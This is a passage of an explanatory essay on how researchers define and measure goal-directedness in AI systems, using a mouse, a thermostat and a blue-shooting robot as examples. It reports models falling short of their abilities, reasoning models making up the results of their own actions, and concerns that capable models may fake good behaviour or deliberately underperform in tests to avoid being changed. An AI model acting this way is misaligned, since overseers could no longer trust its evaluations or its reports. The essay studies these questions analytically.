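On another route, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The device models explained this route better than agent models that had to keep the same goal throughout, but if the agent models could change goals on the way, the triangle was almost certainly an agent. So the verdict depends on which kinds of agent an observer considers. It also depends on the choice of rules for the device models, which could not use the triangle's position. Rules such as "in this square, go left" might have explained more of the routes.

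A system can be classified as a device even when no one has found a good rule for its behavior. A triangle that moved at random for 100 steps was given a 92% probability of being a device, although neither kind of model predicted its movement well.

The triangle that turned at walls is the closest of these cases to the blue-shooting robot. Suppose both kinds of model assign a probability of 90% to each shot the robot takes in an ordinary room, so these shots don't favour either kind. When the robot meets a hologram, the rule still assigns 90% to firing at the blue image, but a model of an agent that wants less blue and understands projectors might assign only 10%. Each shot at a hologram therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the rule by 9, and if the odds start even, they reach 729 to 1 after three such shots.

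However, an agent that wanted less blue but knew nothing about projectors would also fire at the hologram. If we include such an agent among the models, firing at holograms is no longer evidence against having a goal, and our conclusion depends on which description we thought more probable beforehand. Wei Dai's robot is such an agent, so the test can't distinguish it from Alexander's.

Orseau and colleagues recommend giving simpler descriptions a higher probability at the start. This makes a thermostat a borderline case, because "start heating when the temperature is below the setting" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the setting". It also means that a system can count as an agent even if it only reacts. For example, one of the networks in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, only turns positions into moves, but "it wants to win" is a much shorter description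 of it than a list of its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output.

### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would probably choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The paper also gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock is not an agent, because it would be no different if the pipe were wider.

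Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but ice makes it slip in the opposite direction 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose the experimenter puts the cheese on the right only 10% of the time. The two chances swap, so a mouse that wants cheese should start choosing left once it has had enough trials to notice. It should also switch if the cheese stays where it was but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way.

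A further experiment can test whether the mouse wants to be on the right or only goes there to get cheese. Suppose the experimenter hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse cared about its position only because of the cheese, it would no longer have a reason to adjust to changes in the ice. If it keeps adjusting so that it still ends up on the right, it seems to want to be there for some other reason.

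This test resembles Dickinson's instrumental criterion and has a similar weakness, which is that an animal can fail it and still have a goal. Most of Hershberger's chicks never learned to stop chasing the food, but they may still have wanted it. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies the agents in a system, but the proof assumes that agents respond in the best possible way to every change, which no animal does. A failure to adapt is good evidence against a goal only if the system had a fair chance to learn about the change.

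Alexander's robot clearly fails the test, because it would go on firing at blue things even if lasers made them grow. Putting holograms in its path only makes this failure visible. The robot fails without them too, since the test already covers what it would do if its shots stopped working.

Whether we attribute a goal to Wei Dai's robot depends on how we inform it. If it only sees its shots fail, it will keep firing, because it can't revise its model. But if we edit the model so that it predicts that shooting will leave the cells blue, the robot no longer has a reason to shoot. Editing seems a fair way to inform a machine that can't learn, but it requires us to open the machine and find the model.

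### Where the system ends

The result also depends on what we include in the system. Suppose somebody changes a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat is not an agent by this definition. But if its designers had known about the change, they would probably have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat and the process that created it together form an agent.

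They reach a similar conclusion about most machines that learn from rewards. Once training stops, the network generally doesn't adapt if its actions start to have different effects. Training in the changed environment would have produced a different network, so they count the training process as an agent but generally not the finished network.

The blue-shooting robot becomes part of an agent in the same way if we include the Department of Homeland Security, which would presumably send an engineer if its robots kept firing at holograms. But concluding that the robot itself is an agent would be a designer-mechanism confusion. We can check this by applying the test to the robot with the Department and then without it.

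A boundary can also leave out something that helps a machine adapt. A language model's weights don't change while people use it, but the model may stop using a command after reading that the command now deletes files. The network together with the text it has read then passes a version of the test. If we erased the text before every choice, the network couldn't take the change into account. An agent's notebook can help it adapt in the same way.

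Even when we agree on the outer boundary, we have to decide how many parts to describe. Some learning systems contain a "critic", which predicts the reward for each action, and an "actor", which chooses the action with the highest prediction. Suppose the critic predicts 3 for going left and 5 for going right. The actor goes right and the reward is 4, so the critic has an error to correct. If we describe both components, the procedure finds two agents, a critic whose objective is to predict accurately and an actor whose objective is to choose actions that the critic rates highly. If we leave out the critic's predictions, it finds a single agent whose objective is reward.

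Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions, which don't conflict because getting a high reward can be the objective of the whole system without being the objective of either part. They reject a third description, which includes the critic's predictions but treats the actor as an ordinary mechanism. Anyone who relied on it would conclude that the system isn't trying to influence its surroundings.

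### How much better than chance

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) wanted a score for goal-directedness instead of a yes-or-no answer. They also objected that Kenton's procedure requires someone to label certain variables, such as the slipperiness of the ice, as mechanisms. The procedure finds an agent in the mouse example only when those labels are present, although the situation is essentially the same without them.

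Their own measure scores how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by assuming it chooses at random. To calculate it, we must specify which variables are the system's choices and which outcomes it might pursue. We must also be able to try other ways of behaving in the same environment.

For each level of success, they take the most random behaviour that would achieve it. This gives them a set of goal models that range from hopeless to perfect, and they use the one that best predicts the system. If P(choice) is the probability that a goal model gives to the system's actual choice, and there are n options, the score is

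the highest average of [ln P(choice) − ln(1/n)]

where ln is the natural logarithm, and the average is over what the system actually does. If it makes a series of choices, we add up the terms for all of them before averaging.

Suppose a system chooses between two options and picks the target 90% of the time. Let the target be worth 1 and the alternative −1. The goal models then give the target a probability of

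e^β/(e^β + e^−β)

where β measures how reliably the system pursues the goal. The model that fits best has a β of ln 3, or about 1.1, which makes this probability 90%. A random choice would have a probability of 50%, so the score is

0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + ln 2 ≈ 0.37

The score is measured in nats, a unit of information like the bit (one bit is about 0.69 nats). Ten such choices would provide about 3.7 nats of evidence, typically making the goal model about 40 times as good an explanation as chance. In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and a mouse that always does so scores 0.69.

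To score the blue-shooting robot, suppose every room has two targets, and destroying only one of them would reduce the amount of blue. An ordinary room has a blue object and a yellow one, and the robot always hits the blue one. If every room is ordinary, its score for reducing blue is 0.69. A room with a hologram has a blue image and the grey projector that produces it, and the robot always shoots the image, which doesn't reduce the amount of blue. If one room in ten has a hologram, the robot reduces blue 90% of the time, and its score falls to 0.37. If half the rooms have one, its score is 0.

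If all of them do, the score goes back up to 0.69. A system that always does the opposite of what a goal requires is as predictable as one that always does what it requires, so both get the same score. MacDermott and colleagues point out that we could give such a system a negative score instead. But the robot's program is the same in every case, and only the mixture of rooms has changed.

We could avoid this by choosing a different goal, such as hitting whatever registers as blue. The robot would score 0.69 for that goal in every room, but the goal is little more than a description of what the robot does. MacDermott and colleagues warn that any system that always acts the same way in the same situation can get the maximum score if we define its goal in terms of its own actions. They therefore think that scoring a language model on the text it produces wouldn't be very informative.

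A high score doesn't show that a goal explains the behaviour better than a rule would, since the measure compares the goal only with chance. A thermostat that never makes a mistake could get the maximum score, although a short rule predicts its behaviour just as well.

In a small experiment, MacDermott and colleagues scored simulated agents that crossed a grid to reach a goal while avoiding a cliff. Agents that moved at random more often got lower scores. The score for an agent that behaved perfectly also fell, from 37.8 when the goal was a single square to 18.9 when it covered four, because a larger goal is easier to reach by accident. (These scores are high because they add up evidence from many moves.) But when the experimenters searched for whichever goal best fitted the agent's behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 36. With a larger goal, the agent always headed for the nearest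 squares, so it looked as if it wanted only those, although the others gave the same reward.

The measure also has trouble separating ends from means. Suppose a system's choices affect whether it gets a boat only through how much money it saves. MacDermott and colleagues prove that its score for saving money must be at least as high as its score for getting the boat. To find out whether it wants the money for its own sake, we would have to break the connection, as Kenton and colleagues suggest, for example by making boats free.

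### Do language models do their best?

A system may also miss a target because it lacks the ability to hit it. Tom Everitt, who had worked on both of the previous measures, tried to separate effort from ability in language models. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its abilities towards a goal that it has been given. Their score is

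(actual result − random result)/(result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random would give an average height of 15 centimetres, and the model could reach 17 if it measured as carefully as it can. If its towers average 16.5, its score is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.75. A model that measures less well and could reach only 16.5 at best would score 1 for the same towers.

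To estimate what a model could do, Everitt and colleagues tested its abilities one at a time, for example by asking it to find the height of a single block. Each measurement had a random error of around 10%, but the model could take as many as it liked. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured as well while building as it had in that test.

Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were given four main tasks with three to five blocks. One was to build the tall tower, and another was to decide how to divide blocks of known heights into two towers as equal in height as possible. In a harder version of the second task, the model also had to build the two towers, while about a fifth of its actions went wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes appeared. The last task added measuring the blocks to this harder version.

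Most models did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then continued without taking them. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified arrangement, but no better than the other models when it also had to work out the arrangement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully.

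The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Apart from the Gemini models, the order was also similar when Everitt and colleagues made a tower fall down to see whether the model would rebuild it. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. But even with encouragement, it fell far short of what it could have done. The length of the text didn't explain the drop in performance either.

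These results are good evidence that success at a task and effort towards it can differ, but weaker evidence about which goals the models had. Everitt and colleagues tested only the goal in the instructions, and they point out that developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short or finish quickly. A model that stops measuring would therefore get the same score whether it was only weakly pursuing any goal or was pursuing brevity quite effectively.

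The tests date from March and April 2025, so the results may not apply to newer models. Everitt and colleagues also left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often made up the results of their own actions.

The method would be difficult to apply to the blue-shooting robot. In a room with a hologram, a machine that fired in random directions would sometimes hit the projector, whereas the robot never does. The robot would therefore get a negative score for reducing blue if we counted it as able to hit the projector. Its turret can point at the projector, but nothing in its program would make it aim at a grey object. The score depends on whether we define the robot's ability by its turret's range or by its program.

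### What behaviour leaves open

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that problems like these can't be fixed and that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score measures only how well a formal model fits the system somebody has chosen to describe with it.

They worry that in a maze without cheese, a mouse wandering at random would be indistinguishable from one pursuing cheese. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives both mice a score of 0, because neither can affect whether it gets cheese. This avoids calling the wandering mouse goal-directed, but a hungry mouse that searches the whole maze also scores 0, even if it wants cheese as much as ever.

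Their strongest objection is about how precisely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat. It may want to eat now or save food for later. We can test some of these possibilities, for example by offering the mouse bread. But each answer raises a more detailed question, and no experiment can rule out every alternative at once.

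Other agents make the calculation harder. Suppose two mice are competing for the same cheese and one walks away. It might be bluffing, or it might have a poor sense of smell. To tell which, we would have to model what each mouse expects the other to do. Rajcic and Søgaard note that the work required by one standard method grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Doing this for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which were exchanging messages and dividing up tasks, would be far harder.

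These objections show that a score is relative to a choice of variables, but that doesn't make it arbitrary. A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 kilometres an hour relative to the ground, and both are facts about the passenger. Similarly, once we specify blue objects and a certain set of rooms, the robot's score doesn't depend on who calculates it. Reporting the score without these choices is misleading, because it implies that the robot has a goal-directedness of 0.37 whatever variables we choose.

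Systems that understand their situation pose another problem. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good objectives as systems become more capable. A model with a different objective may behave helpfully because that is useful to it, as Hubinger and his colleagues feared, or deliberately do badly in a test, arguably to avoid being changed. More tests of the same kind may not help, because the model could have the same reason to behave that way in all of them. This problem cannot arise with Alexander's robot, which is not aware of being tested.

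### Evidence from inside the network

In principle, we can distinguish machines that behave identically by looking inside them. We could stop Wei Dai's robot from shooting by changing either its predictions or its utility function while leaving the other unchanged. We could change the colour that triggers Alexander's robot, but it has no predictions or utility function to change.

The parts of a neural network aren't labelled, so researchers often train a second program, called a probe or classifier, to recognise some property from the network's internal activity. Rajcic and Søgaard describe work by Xu and Rivera, who trained classifiers on the activity of models that had learned from sparse or dense feedback, and took sparse feedback as a sign of goal-directedness. This is reasonable, since a system that gets feedback only occasionally may need to work towards it over many steps. But a classifier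 could learn to recognise some other effect of the training, and a network trained on sparse feedback might still have learned only a set of fixed responses. It would be a mistake to define a goal by the training method and then treat the classifier's success as evidence that the network has one.

A probe can find information about a target in a network that isn't pursuing it. The network might track the cheese's location in order to avoid it, or might not use the information at all. To test for pursuit, experimenters need to change the network's internal activity and see what it then does. If they change the activity that seems to represent the cheese's location so that it represents a different place, a network that was heading for the cheese should go to that place instead, and find different routes there from different starting points.

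That would be much better evidence than a probe alone, but a thermostat also changes what it does when somebody changes its setting. To show that a network acts for an outcome, experimenters would also have to find its predictions about what its actions will cause and change those separately, as we could with Wei Dai's robot. Some networks might combine their predictions and preferences so thoroughly that no change affects only one of them, and failing to separate them wouldn't prove that the network had no goal.

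MacDermott and colleagues also suggest applying their measure to a network's internal states. Researchers would search for a goal defined over the network's own representation of the world, as well as testing whether an agent's choices serve some outcome in the world. This might identify what Wei Dai's robot pursues more accurately than any description of real blue objects, since the robot scores coloured cells in its grid. But the earlier caution still applies, because if the internal states include the network's plans for its next action, the search could find a "goal" that only restates what the network is about to do.

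The block-stacking experiment would be a good place to combine the two kinds of evidence. If a model stops measuring because it prefers short answers, some of its internal activity might track the length of its answer and make it more likely to stop. Weakening that activity should then make the model measure more blocks and write longer answers in unrelated tasks. If the model measured no more blocks than before, a preference for short answers would be a less likely explanation, though the experimenters might have weakened the wrong activity.
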